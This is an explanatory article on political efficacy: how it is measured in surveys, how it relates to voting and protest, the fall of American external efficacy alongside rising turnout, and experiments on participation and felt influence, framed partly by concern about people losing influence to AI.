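# Political efficacy: how feeling powerless affects voting, protest and the defense of equal rights

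## What political efficacy is and how it is measured

Political efficacy is a person's sense that they can understand politics and that government responds to people like them. Political scientists have asked about it in surveys since 1952, mostly to explain why some people vote and others don't. One citizen among millions has very little say over something as large as artificial intelligence (AI), so political efficacy also bears on the newer question of whether people who think their say is negligible will still use, value and defend it.

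Using a right, valuing it and defending it are separate outcomes. When a town votes on whether to allow a data center, for example, a resident uses her right to vote by casting a ballot. She values it if she would refuse $500 to give it up. She defends it if the council moves to cancel the vote and she loses a day's wages to go and object. In each case she has a formal equal say, meaning the same legal right to take part as everyone else. Someone who skips every election could still be furious at losing the vote, so turnout alone does not show how people would respond to losing that right.

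Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without anyone seizing power, so it matters how people treat rights that seem to count for less each year.

Surveys of political efficacy record felt influence, which is how much a person thinks their own actions, or their group's, change a decision. Felt influence can differ greatly from actual influence, how much those actions really change it.

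### The original survey questions

Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller, researchers at the University of Michigan, introduced the concept of political efficacy in *The Voter Decides*, their 1954 book on the 1952 American presidential election. They defined it as "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact" on politics. The second half of the definition, quoted in Arzheimer's *Political Efficacy* (2008), is "that it is worth while to perform one's civic duties". The definition therefore combined two different ideas, influence and duty, which caused problems later.

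The Michigan group asked a national sample to agree or disagree with five statements. As Arzheimer notes, the researchers chose statements that seemed interesting and relevant in the politics of the time, without an overarching theory to guide the wording. In *Dutch-American comparisons of the 'sense of political efficacy'*, Mokken (1969) used the 1952 answers to calculate how well responses to each statement fit with responses to the other four. Mokken wanted a score of at least 0.30, on a measure that would be about 0 if people had answered at random and can reach 1.

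| Statement | Efficacious answer | Fit with the others, US 1952 | Later classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think" | Disagree | 0.37 | External |
| "People like me don't have any say about what the government does" | Disagree | 0.38 | External |
| Politics sometimes seems "so complicated that a person like me can't really understand what's going on" | Disagree | 0.37 | Internal |
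| "Voting is the only way that people like me can have any say" in running the government | Disagree | 0.00 | Internal |
| How people vote "is the main thing that decides how things are run" | Agree | 0.08 | Left out of the scale |

Campbell and his colleagues dropped the last statement because it did not fit the scale. By Mokken's measure, the statement that voting is the only way to have a say fitted even worse, and both statements fitted poorly again in a 1965 Dutch survey. The wording may explain the problem with the voting statement. A person can disagree with it because she has other ways of being heard, or because she thinks that even voting gives her no say. The scale counts her answer as efficacious in either case. The American National Election Studies, the long-running survey that grew out of the Michigan work, regularly repeated the other three statements from 1956 on.

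### Internal, external and collective efficacy

Two of the three surviving statements are about government and one is about the respondent. Robert Lane pointed out this difference in 1959, and in 1974 George Balch showed statistically that the answers form two separate but closely related dimensions. One dimension, internal efficacy, is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it competently. The other, external efficacy, is the belief that government and officials respond to people like oneself. The statement that officials don't care what "people like me" think is a standard survey item for external efficacy.

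That left internal efficacy with a single dependable question, which was negatively worded. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991) tested four new questions in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*. A typical one reads "I consider myself to be well qualified to participate in politics", and the British household survey Understanding Society has since borrowed it from the American election survey. Respondents choose among five answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree, and researchers add up the four scores for a total between 0 and 16. Niemi and his co-authors found that the four questions measure one thing, distinct from both external efficacy and trust in government.

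A person can be high on one kind of efficacy and low on the other. A retired engineer who follows AI policy closely but is sure that no official will ever read her letters has high internal and low external efficacy. Her neighbor, who believes that the government listens but finds the subject baffling, has low internal and high external efficacy. Arzheimer notes that some theorists of democracy who prefer to leave politics largely to elites consider the neighbor's combination best for stability.

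De Moor (2015) further divides external efficacy into an input side, which is whether officials take in what citizens want, and an output side, which is whether government can then do anything about it. The older survey items measure only the input side. This gap matters for AI because a citizen might think her government is attentive but powerless over the companies that build the technology.

Collective efficacy is the belief that one's group can reach its goals by acting together. The psychologist Albert Bandura first studied people's confidence in their own abilities, then extended the idea to groups. A worker may consider her own vote worthless and still expect a union of 50,000 members to influence a minister. The 1952 survey items don't separate individual from collective efficacy, because "people like me" could mean the respondent alone or everyone in her position, and her answer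 doesn't show which she meant.

### Alienation and trust

From the late 1960s, researchers began to treat low efficacy as a symptom of political alienation, a lasting estrangement from politics that includes more than feeling powerless. Seeman (1959), in *On the Meaning of Alienation*, identified five senses in which sociologists had used the word "alienation". Powerlessness is the expectation that nothing one does will bring about the outcome one wants. Meaninglessness is not knowing what to believe, and normlessness is the expectation that only breaking the rules gets results. Isolation is detachment from the goals that one's society values, and self-estrangement is doing things only for an outside reward. In 1970 the political scientist Ada Finifter applied the first four to politics and found, using American survey answers, that powerlessness and normlessness were separate attitudes.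 A citizen can therefore feel powerless but still think that the rules are fair and that most officials follow them.

Trusting a government means expecting it to act properly, whether or not one can influence it. Internal efficacy is a judgment about oneself, so it implies nothing about trust. External efficacy is closer to trust, and survey answers on the two tend to go together, but a contented subject of a kind monarch would trust the government without having any influence over it. Collective efficacy can be high where trust is low, as in a protest movement that expects to force the government to act. The normlessness part of alienation overlaps with distrust, though distrust may apply only to the people now in office and end when they leave. Researchers have often failed to distinguish these concepts. A National Election Study report on new survey questions found "considerable confusion"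 about efficacy and trust from the start, with scholars disagreeing over what the standard questions measured.

### Where felt influence enters the decision to vote

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published an equation for the reward of voting:

R = pB − C + D

R is the reward a person gets from voting, and she votes if it is above zero. B is how much better off she would be if her candidate won, and p is the probability that her vote changes the result. C is the time and trouble voting takes. D is what she gets from the act of voting regardless of who wins, mainly the satisfaction of doing her civic duty.

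Earlier theorists, above all the economist Anthony Downs, left out a duty term of this kind and so had trouble explaining why millions of people vote. One vote changes the outcome only if the other votes are exactly tied or the preferred candidate is one vote behind. If a coin toss settles ties, breaking a tie raises the candidate's chance of winning from one half to certainty, and creating a tie raises it from zero to one half. So p is half the probability that the other votes fall in one of these two ways, which is tiny in a large electorate. *The Ethical Voter* repeats a remark by one of B. F. Skinner's characters that a voter is more likely to die on the way to the polls than to cast the deciding ballot. Suppose that p is 1 in 100 million and that a voter values her candidate's victory at $10,000. Then pB is worth a hundredth of a cent, and the effort of a ten-minute walk to the polling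 station outweighs it.

A voter's sense of influence enters the equation through p, because her decision depends on how likely she thinks her vote is to change the result. Her estimate can be well above the true probability, and it rises when a race looks close. Riker and Ordeshook tested their equation on the Michigan surveys of 1952, 1956 and 1960. They treated expecting a close race as a sign of high p and caring who won as a sign of high B, and they measured D by answers to questions about citizen duty. Higher values of each were associated with a higher rate of reported voting.

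If a person is convinced that her vote cannot matter, her p is zero, and so is pB, however much she cares about the result. But her sense of duty, D, does not change. On this account, people who feel powerless will keep voting if they feel a duty to vote and stop if they don't.

The prediction depends on people keeping p and D separate, and there are signs that they don't. One statement on the Michigan duty scale was that so many others vote in national elections that "it doesn't matter much to me whether I vote or not". Disagreeing counted as a sense of duty. But the statement is also about how little one vote matters, and Mokken records that Janowitz and Marvick used it to measure efficacy on the same 1952 data. The Michigan group stopped asking the duty questions in 1964, partly because the answers so closely resembled those on efficacy. The D term itself includes the satisfaction of affirming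 one's own efficacy, according to Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, a set of graduate students' notes on the paper. If a sense of duty rests partly on the belief that voting has an effect, losing that belief could weaken the sense of duty too.

Critics have objected that D makes the theory empty, since any voter becomes rational once we assume she enjoys voting. Looking back at the 1968 paper in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook (2006) answered that nobody raises this complaint when hunger explains why a person walks into a restaurant. His reply is fair as long as researchers measure duty separately, as the 1968 paper did, and do not infer it from whether someone voted. It is harder to answer the objection that supporters of small parties often switch to a larger one that has a chance of winning. Duty alone gives them no reason to switch, so they must be giving some weight to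 p and B.

The equation also covers only one election. Someone whose R is negative this November may still refuse to give up her right to vote, because she expects that some later election will be close or will matter more to her.

### How closely efficacy and participation go together

Oser and colleagues (2022), in *How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation*, pooled existing survey evidence. From 1,356 candidate studies they kept 48, all of which measured efficacy, offline participation and online participation (such as signing petitions or contacting officials through social media) in the same respondents. These studies gave 184 estimates from 51,860 respondents in 28 countries. The surveys ran from 2000 to 2016, and about half of the studies used American samples.

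The simple correlation between efficacy and political participation was about 0.38 for offline participation and 0.35 for online, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group of 200 people were politically active, and 100 of the 200 had high efficacy and 100 had low, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69 of the active people had high efficacy and 31 had low. Most of the estimates came from statistical models that also accounted for other differences between respondents, and these were much smaller, at 0.154 for offline participation and 0.135 for online. In the same example, a correlation of 0.154 would mean about 58 active people with high efficacy and 42 with low. In both sets of figures, the difference between online and offline participation could be due to chance, which is some evidence against the suspicion that people sign online petitions without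 believing in them.

Results vary widely around these averages. Oser and colleagues calculated that the estimate from a new study could plausibly fall between −0.11 and 0.38. In some surveys, including one of students in Hong Kong, people with more efficacy were slightly less active online.

The headline figures combine internal, external and other kinds of efficacy. Earlier research on offline participation, which Oser and colleagues review, had generally found a stronger link with internal than with external efficacy. *Powerless in the digital age?* (2023), a separate review of 193 studies, found the same pattern for digital media use, which is a broader category than participation. If the pattern holds generally, feeling competent matters more to whether people take part than thinking that officials listen.

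Oser and colleagues also found that offline participation depended less on efficacy in countries with cleaner elections, freer expression and stronger civil society, possibly because people need less confidence in themselves where institutions make it easy to act. However, this pattern appeared only in the larger set of estimates, not in the smaller set of simple correlations.

None of this shows that efficacy makes people participate. Participation may build efficacy, as when someone joins a campaign, wins, and then feels more able to influence politics. Something else may also produce both. Campbell and his colleagues assumed that people of higher social status would feel more influential, and education and money also make it easier to participate, apart from any effect on efficacy. Statistical controls help only with differences that a survey measured, and they can hide part of the effect.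 If efficacy makes people more interested in politics and that interest leads them to vote, a model that holds interest constant leaves out this part of the effect. Following the same people over time would help show which came first, but only eight of the 48 studies did so. Experiments that change people's sense of influence provide better evidence about cause.

### Comparing answers from different countries

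To study the effects of political efficacy, researchers first need to know that people who give the same survey answer mean the same thing. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) showed that they can mean very different things. In June 2002, surveys for the World Health Organization asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

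Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out the party that had governed their country for about seven decades and nothing like that had happened in China.

King and colleagues had also asked everyone to rate five fictional people on the same scale. All five lack clean drinking water, but they differ in what they can do about it. Alison and her neighbors back an opposition candidate who looks set to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition to the parties. Jane thinks it futile to vote for the opposition because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could fix the problem but have put industrial development first. Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

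Moses has the same amount of say no matter who is rating him. If one respondent gives him "no say at all" and another gives him "some say", they are using the words differently, and the researcher can correct for it. The simplest correction throws away the words and keeps only the respondent's position relative to the fictional people. Write y for her rating of herself and z₁ to z₅ for her ratings of the five, from Moses up to Alison. Her corrected score C is then:

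- 1 if y is below z₁
- 2 if y equals z₁
- 3 if y lies between z₁ and z₂
- and so on, up to 11 if y is above z₅

Suppose a woman in China says she has "little say" and Moses has "some say", which gives her a corrected score of 1. A man in Mexico says he and Moses both have "no say at all" and rates the other four higher, which gives him a corrected score of 2. Her corrected score is lower than his, even though her raw answer was higher.

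The same thing happened in the real data. After the correction, the Mexican respondents scored higher than the Chinese respondents on how much say they had, and 40 percent of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below Moses.

This correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the fictional people, which would fail if those who feel inferior held themselves to a higher standard. The second is that respondents understand each story in the same way. If some took a story to be about elections and others took it to be about personal connections, their ratings would not be comparable. King and colleagues had no independent measure of efficacy to check the corrected ranking against. They trusted it because it matched the two countries' recent political history, and they limited the comparison to the provinces surveyed.

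That check favors a measure that tracks actual influence, which is the right choice for comparing countries. Words like "some" and "a lot" cause the same difficulty in surveys that compare how much say people in different countries feel they have over AI. It is less clear that the corrected score better predicts what a person will do, since someone who regards a very small say as "a lot" may well vote because of it.

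## American elections since 1952: feeling unheard and turning out to vote

Studying one country over time avoids some of the problems of comparing China and Mexico. From 1952 to 2024, the American National Election Studies (ANES) have asked Americans whether they agree with the two original Michigan statements on external efficacy. In 1952, 31 percent agreed that people like them had no say in what the government does, and 35 percent agreed that officials didn't care what they thought.

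The ANES also combines the answers into an index of external efficacy, using a rule in the University of Michigan's *VAR CF0648 INDEX- EXTERNAL EFFICACY ITEMS*. Agreeing with a statement counts as 0, disagreeing as 100 and neither as 50, and the index is the average. A woman who thinks she has no say but that officials care scores 50. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, calculated the national average for several years. The table shows three of their averages beside turnout among eligible voters. The turnout figures come from Brookings' *Turnout in Presidential and House Elections, 1930–2022* (2024) for the earlier years and from Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024* for the latest.

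| Year | External efficacy (0–100) | Turnout in the presidential election |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 67.8 | 63.4% |
| 2000 | 46.8 | 54.3% |
| 2024 | 22.1 | 63.9% |

Efficacy fell by two-thirds between 1952 and 2024, yet turnout was about the same in both years. The two turnout sources use slightly different counting methods, but their figures for 2020 differ by only half a percentage point.

Efficacy fell unevenly. Druckman and colleagues found that it rose in the 1990s and then declined steadily. Answers to a similar question from the Pew Research Center also rose and fell. In 1994, 33 percent of Americans thought most elected officials cared what people like them thought. The share was about 44 percent in 2002, during a period of goodwill toward government after the September 11 attacks, and then dropped back to 34 percent. By July 2023, 85 percent said most elected officials don't care.

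Some of the long decline could come from changes in the survey. Respondents could not answer "neither agree nor disagree" until 1988, according to *Public Offices Don't Care*, an online guide to the ANES question. If undecided people had mostly disagreed before then, the new option would have lowered the index even if no one's opinion changed. That might explain part of the fall between 1952 and 2000, but not the fall from 47 to 22 after 2000, because the option was available throughout that period. The ANES also began interviewing people online in 2012, but Druckman and colleagues found the same general trend in the face-to-face interviews alone.

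A harder problem is that the response rate fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 33 percent for face-to-face interviews in 2024. If people who feel ignored by government are also more likely to refuse interviews, the true average for 2024 is even lower than 22.

### Explaining the fall in turnout after 1960

For a long time, the American record seemed to fit the simple view that people who feel unheard stop voting. According to Brookings, turnout in presidential elections fell from 64.9 percent in 1960 to 54.7 percent in 1980. In *The Decline of Electoral Participation in America*, Abramson and Aldrich (1982) analyzed eight presidential election surveys. They attributed between two-thirds and seven-tenths of the decline to the combined effect of Americans' weakening attachment to political parties and their declining belief that government responded to them.

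Abramson and Aldrich had less data for midterm elections, when Americans elect Congress but not a president. They estimated that the same two trends explained between two-fifths and one-half of the fall in midterm turnout from 1966 to 1978.

An invented example shows how this kind of calculation works. Suppose that 30 percent of citizens have low efficacy and 50 percent of them vote, while 70 percent have high efficacy and 70 percent of them vote. Total turnout is then:

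0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 70 = 64 percent

Twenty years later, half of all citizens have low efficacy. If each group still votes at its old rate, total turnout is:

0.50 × 50 + 0.50 × 70 = 60 percent

If the share of people with low political efficacy rises by 20 points, and their turnout is 20 points lower than other people's, predicted turnout falls by 4 points. If turnout actually falls by 6 points, a researcher attributes two-thirds of the fall to lower efficacy.

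The calculation relies on a weak assumption, that each group keeps its old turnout rate. It treats the 20-point gap between different people at one time as the change that would follow if a person moved from one group to the other. If low-efficacy citizens vote less because they are poorer or less educated, and the people who join them later are neither, the newcomers might keep voting at 70 percent and turnout would not fall.

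In *Simple Explanations of Turnout Decline*, Cassel and Luskin (1988) argued that Abramson and Aldrich and two similar studies used measures that overstated how much of the decline they explained, and that models with so few variables look more successful than they are. One reason is that some trends should have raised turnout, as Abramson and Aldrich acknowledged. Education is a likely example, since more Americans were finishing high school and college, and educated people vote more. Census Bureau figures in *Voter Participation* show that 78 percent of people with a bachelor's degree reported voting in 2020, compared with 56 percent of those with only a high school diploma.

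In the invented example, suppose rising education should have added 4 points to turnout. Turnout should then have risen from 64 to 68 percent, but it fell to 58. That leaves a fall of 10 points to explain instead of 6, and lower efficacy accounts for only 4 of them. Leaving education out of the model can also exaggerate the 20-point gap, because differences in education may account for part of it. Cassel and Luskin concluded that the few variables in these studies left most of the decline unexplained.

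Their criticism weakens the estimate but does not show that efficacy had no effect. Abramson and Aldrich's headline figure also combines efficacy with party attachment, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to efficacy.

### High turnout with very low efficacy

Turnout later rose while efficacy kept falling. This began around 2004, when turnout in the presidential election reached 60.7 percent, six points higher than in 2000. Midterm turnout took longer to recover. In 2014 it was 36.7 percent by Ballotpedia's count, the lowest level in 70 years according to Bach (2018) in *Fortune*.

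Turnout in the 2018 midterms was 50.0 percent, the highest for a midterm since 1914. In 2020, 66.6 percent of eligible voters voted, more than in any other presidential election since at least 1920, according to Ballotpedia's *Voter turnout in presidential elections, 1840-2024*. Turnout in 2024 was 63.9 percent, lower than in 2020 but higher than in every presidential election from 1972 to 2016. In the November 2026 midterms, turnout was 49 percent, second only to 2018 among midterms in more than a century, according to Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats' Blue Wave* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post*.

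Abramson and Aldrich's account can partly explain this, because party attachment recovered. In the ANES figures collected in *Voter Participation*, the share of Americans who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans fell from 37 percent in 1960 to 27 percent in 1980. It had risen to 31 percent by 2000 and 44 percent by 2020, higher than in 1952. Lower efficacy could therefore have continued to discourage voting while stronger party loyalty encouraged it.

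The recovery in party attachment looks too small to account for the rise, though. Suppose turnout is 20 points higher among strong partisans than among other people, and 20 points higher among people who feel heard than among those who don't. Both gaps are invented, but they are large. The rise in strong partisans from 31 to 44 percent would then add 2.6 points to turnout, and the fall in people who feel heard from 47 to 22 percent would subtract 5. Turnout should have dropped by about 2 points after 2000, but by 2024 it had risen by almost 10. Something else must have added about 12 points, or efficacy has much less effect on turnout than the example assumes.

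### What could have raised turnout

Growing hostility between the parties is one possible explanation. The ANES asks people to rate how much they like each party from 0 to 100. Druckman and colleagues found that partisans gave the other party an average of 41 in 2000 and 19 in 2024. This hostility raises B in the voting equation, which is how much a voter cares which party wins. She can be sure that officials ignore people like her and still badly want to keep the other party out of office.

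The growth in hostility only loosely matches the timing of the rise in turnout. Hostility had been growing for over a decade by 2014, when midterm turnout hit its low point, and it grew too gradually to explain a jump of 13 points in the next four years. Donald Trump's presidency was a more sudden change. Choi Ran (2026) reports in *US midterm turnout 49%, second highest since 1914*, a Korean news article, that Tom Bonier, a former Democratic strategist, credited Trump with bringing both supporters and opponents to the polls. Trump was in office for the midterms of 2018 and 2026 and for the election of 2020. Yet turnout in the 2022 midterms, under Joe Biden, was 46.2 percent, almost 10 points above 2014, so Trump's presence in office can't be the whole explanation either.

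There is some direct evidence that voters thought the stakes were high. Before the 2026 midterms, the American Communities Project reported that 42 percent of registered voters considered them much more important than past midterms. This evidence would be stronger if pollsters had asked the same question before a low-turnout election such as 2014, since campaigns routinely tell people that the coming election matters more than the last.

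The pollster Daron Shaw, also quoted by Choi, thought anger about the economy, the war with Iran and fuel prices had brought out many people who don't usually vote.

Turnout may also have risen because voting became less trouble, which lowers C in the equation. Michigan expanded early and postal voting and then set a state turnout record of 72 percent in 2024, according to States United's *Voter Turnout in 2024 Remained High in Key States*. But Michigan was also one of the states that decided the presidency, so campaigns had good reason to seek out its voters. Turnout also rose in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which were just as closely contested. Easier voting probably helped in 2020, when many states expanded postal voting because of the pandemic, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in 2018, before that expansion.

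The effect of campaigning is easiest to see by comparing states. Presidential candidates concentrate on the few states that either party could win. National Popular Vote, a group that wants to replace the state-by-state system of electing presidents, calculated in *Voter turnout in the seven closely divided battleground states was 11% higher* (2025) that seven states hosted 246 of the 262 campaign events in the 2024 general election. Turnout in those states was about 7 percentage points, or 11 percent, higher than in the rest of the country. Some of that difference may come from the closeness of the race rather than the campaigning, because a voter in a close state has more reason to think her ballot could matter.

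Even if campaigning produced the whole difference, it would explain little of the national rise. The group's figures imply turnout of about 64 percent in the states that candidates mostly ignored, almost 10 points above the national rate in 2000. Similarly, turnout in the 2026 midterms averaged 52 percent in the states with close Senate races, only 3 points above the national figure.

Higher stakes are the most plausible of these explanations because they affect voters in every state, whatever its voting rules. But the only evidence is that several things changed at about the same time.

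### Differences between people and changes over time

Efficacy may still matter when turnout is high and efficacy is low, because people who feel heard may still vote more than people who don't, even if both groups vote more than they used to. National totals don't show whether that gap has persisted. The table below uses invented turnout figures for each group, chosen to match the real national totals closely. The shares of people who feel heard come from the efficacy index, treated as a percentage for simplicity.

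| | Share who feel heard | Their turnout | Turnout of everyone else | Total turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 47% | 65% | 45% | 54.4% |
| 2024, if the gap stayed at 20 points | 22% | 79.5% | 59.5% | 63.9% |
| 2024, if the gap closed | 22% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% |

Both versions of 2024 fit the actual result equally well. Choosing between them would require separate turnout figures for high- and low-efficacy people in each election. The ANES online guide divides its results by age, gender, race, education, region, party and political knowledge, but not by efficacy, and Druckman and colleagues don't report turnout that way either. Oser and colleagues' pooled surveys can't answer the question because they ended in 2016 and covered many kinds of participation besides voting. It is therefore unknown whether the voting gap between the two groups persisted in the high-turnout elections since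 2018.

The totals do set a minimum for how many people voted despite feeling unheard. Suppose again that 22 percent of eligible voters felt heard in 2024, and that all of them voted. They would account for 22 of the 63.9 points of turnout. The other 42 points would have to come from the remaining 78 percent, so at least 54 percent of the people who felt unheard must have voted. The minimum would be lower if many respondents gave mixed answers, because fewer than 78 percent would then clearly count as unheard. Even so, millions of Americans evidently vote while doubting that officials care what they think.

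Who feels unheard has also changed. In the 1950s, more than 90 percent of college graduates rejected the statement that they had no say, according to the blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (Just the Social Facts, 2021). Efficacy has since fallen among both graduates and non-graduates, apparently faster among graduates. Druckman and colleagues found that Black Americans and Democrats used to have lower external efficacy than White Americans and Republicans, but that these gaps have disappeared.

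This could explain part of the puzzle. The people who felt unheard used to be mostly less educated, and many of them would have been unlikely to vote anyway. The group now includes many graduates who vote habitually, so its turnout could rise even if no individual voted more than before.

The meaning of feeling unheard may also have changed. In a separate survey by the Pew Research Center, 74 percent of people with low political efficacy said the federal government needed very major reform, compared with 48 percent of those with high efficacy. People who want such reform may be voting because they are dissatisfied with how little say they have. Druckman and colleagues speculate that low efficacy and low trust have helped politicians who run against established institutions. Such candidates give people who feel ignored someone to vote for.

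These surveys can't show how a person's voting changes when she stops believing that officials listen, because the ANES generally interviews different people in each election.

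## Experiments that raised turnout or the sense of influence

Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, give some idea of whether feeling heard leads people to participate or the reverse. In an experiment, the researcher decides who receives an intervention and can measure its effect.

### Panel studies

Suppose researchers interview the same people twice, a few years apart, and record each person's efficacy (E) and political participation (P) both times. In the simplest version of a panel analysis, they then estimate two equations:

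E₂ = aE₁ + cP₁

P₂ = bP₁ + fE₁

Among people who started with the same efficacy, c measures how much higher efficacy is at the second interview for those who were politically active at the first. Among people who started equally active, f measures how much more active those with higher initial efficacy are later. If both are on the same scale and c is larger than f, participation seems to shape efficacy more than efficacy shapes participation.

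The political scientist Steven Finkel analyzed an American panel in *Reciprocal Effects of Participation and Political Efficacy* (1985). According to the summary in Gastil and Xenos's *Of Attitudes and Engagement* (2010), participation and external efficacy, or people's view of the government, influenced each other. Internal efficacy, or people's view of their own competence, increased participation, but participation did not increase internal efficacy.

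A 1992 Australian study by Stenner-Day and Fischle, also summarized by Gastil and Xenos, found nearly the opposite. Conventional participation and party activism raised internal efficacy but not external efficacy, and efficacy did not raise either kind of activity. Both studies found that participation can change efficacy, but they differ on which kind.

The effect may also depend on how people participate. Finkel (1987), in *The Effects of Participation on Political Efficacy and Political Support*, followed West Germans in the mid-1970s. Campaigning affected their sense of efficacy, while voting increased their support for the system of government. Peaceful protest had little effect on either. Campaigning may affect efficacy more than voting does because volunteers spend weeks with candidates and voters and see some results of their work, while voting takes a few minutes and people never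 learn whether their ballots mattered.

The strongest panel evidence that participation precedes efficacy comes from young people. Quintelier and van Deth (2014), in *Supporting Democracy*, used three rounds of interviews with more than 3,000 adolescents. Political engagement had clearly stronger effects on efficacy, political interest, confidence and ideas of good citizenship than those attitudes had on engagement. But adolescents are still forming their political views, so joining a first campaign may change them more than it would change a 50-year-old who has voted regularly.

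In *Unequal Turnout Among the Newly Enfranchised*, Garritzmann, Roßteutscher and colleagues (2025) followed new voters in three German states and found that efficacy predicted first-time turnout more strongly among those from disadvantaged backgrounds. They argue that these young people often lack other influences that lead people to vote, such as politically active parents. Among those who voted the first time, disadvantaged young people were as likely as their better-off peers to vote again.

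Participation could raise people's sense of influence even when it achieves nothing. Gastil and Xenos describe the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A woman who has given up three weekends to knock on doors may conclude that she believes it makes a difference.

Even with repeated interviews, panel studies can mislead when something else affects both participation and efficacy. Suppose a woman moves in with a politically active partner shortly before her first interview. She starts going to meetings with him at once, but his confidence in politics influences hers only slowly. By the second interview her efficacy has risen, and in the first equation the rise looks like an effect of the meetings, although her partner led to both.

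Imprecise survey questions can also bias the comparison. If efficacy is harder to measure than participation, two people with the same efficacy score at the first interview may differ in actual efficacy, and the more efficacious person is more likely to participate. When her higher efficacy shows up in the next interview, it looks like a result of her participation. This error makes c too large and f too small, which favors the conclusion that participation comes first.

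If a burst of confidence leads someone to join a protest within a week, interviews two years apart will probably miss the effect.

### Paying people to vote in San Francisco

Political scientist Victoria Shineman avoided the problem of hidden causes by changing turnout herself. She surveyed San Francisco residents before and after the November 2011 election, in which the city chose a mayor, a sheriff and a district attorney and voted on eight ballot propositions. She made registering and voting easier for some residents and offered them $25 to cast a ballot (Shineman 2013, *A Critical Test of Habitual Voting and Residual Mobilization*). The offer raised turnout by more than 33 percentage points, according to official voting records.

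Comparing voters with non-voters would still be misleading, because people who vote differ from people who don't in many ways. In Shineman, in *Isolating the Effects of Electoral Participation on Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, the comparison is instead between everyone who received the offer and everyone who didn't, whether or not they voted. Chance alone decided who was in which group, so the groups should have been alike on average before the offer. The effect of voting is then:

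effect of voting = difference in average efficacy between the groups ÷ difference in turnout between the groups

Suppose, using invented scores, that average efficacy after the election is 52 out of 100 in the group with the offer and 50 in the other group. Only about a third of the first group voted because of the offer, so that third must have produced the whole difference of 2 points. Dividing 2 by 0.33 gives an effect of about 6 points for each person who voted because of the offer.

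The calculation assumes that the offer changed efficacy only by getting people to vote, which could be wrong. Someone who gets help with registration may feel more capable of dealing with politics even if she then stays home, and her new confidence would be wrongly counted as an effect of voting. The estimate also covers only the people whom the offer moved, not habitual voters or people who would not vote for $25. Under Bem's theory, payment might even weaken the effect, since a paid voter can attribute her vote to the money rather than to a belief in voting.

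Shineman applied this method to several kinds of efficacy and to political trust. *Evidence that Casting a Ballot Increases Political Trust* (Shineman 2018) reports results on trust. Voting increased people's trust in both the voting system and the newly elected government. The effect was strongest among people who approved of the election result and among those who had not been registered before.

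These results don't show whether voting also raised efficacy. A voter whose candidate becomes mayor may trust city hall more without thinking it will listen to her. The larger effect among satisfied voters suggests that some of the new trust came from liking the result.

Shineman checked the records for the 2012 general election and found that getting residents to vote in 2011 did not by itself make them more likely to vote again. Turnout was higher only among those who had been mobilized in a way that also made it easier to vote and get information later. If voting raised efficacy, and efficacy made people vote, the other residents Shineman brought to the polls in 2011 should have been more likely to vote in 2012 too.

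That is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the expected effect would be hard to detect. Suppose voting raises a person's efficacy by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). Suppose also that each standard deviation of efficacy raises the chance of voting by 8 percentage points. That is about what the smaller correlation in Oser and colleagues' pooled surveys would imply if it were entirely causal and half of people voted. Each person the offer brought to the polls in 2011 would then be 1.6 points more likely to vote in 2012. Since the offer brought out only a third of its group, turnout in the whole group would rise by about half a point. Detecting a rise that small reliably would take more than 100,000 people in each group.

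Other researchers have found that voting once makes people more likely to vote again. Shineman's 2013 paper cites an experiment in which people mobilized for the 1998 congressional election were also more likely to vote in November 1999. A greater sense of influence is only one of many possible reasons. A new voter also stays on the register, knows where the polling station is, and starts hearing from campaigns, which concentrate on people with a record of voting.

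### A cartoon about a climate march

To test whether a sense of influence leads people to act, a researcher has to raise that sense without also making it easier to act. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, tried this in an online experiment with 5,879 Americans who believed that humans cause climate change and did not know that the government had recently made substantial progress on it. At the start, only 18 percent agreed at least somewhat that the US government responds when groups of citizens push for policies on issues like climate change.

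All participants watched a short video about climate targets. For a randomly chosen two-thirds, the video also covered the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, which Congress had passed in August 2022. Half of this group then watched a five-minute cartoon about Annie, who loses her dog in a heatwave. An elderly man persuades her that citizens in a democracy can demand change, and she recruits people for a climate march. Thousands come, her television interview airs nationwide, and the government passes a climate bill. The researchers wrote the script, and the film cost about $11,000.

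Learning about the law raised external efficacy by 0.07 standard deviations, and the cartoon raised it by a further 0.51. If efficacy scores follow a bell curve, a person in the middle of the group would score higher than about 53 percent of it after an increase of 0.07, and higher than about 69 percent after an increase of 0.51.

The increase looks smaller in numerical estimates. Page and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that Congress would pass a climate bill if 2 percent of Americans contacted their representatives to support it, and again if 10 percent did. People who had seen neither the news nor the cartoon thought the higher share would add about 9 percentage points to the bill's chances. The cartoon raised that figure by only 0.9 of a point, even though it made participants agree much more strongly that citizens matter.

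The researchers then gave each participant the chance to promise part of a possible $80 prize to climate groups, click through to a website for emailing Congress, and, in the second half of the study, open a map of upcoming climate marches. News of the law changed none of these actions. The cartoon raised average donations by 19 percent, from $14.94 to about $17.80, and raised the share of people opening the map from about 8 to 12 percent, a 54 percent increase. It had no detectable effect on emails to Congress.

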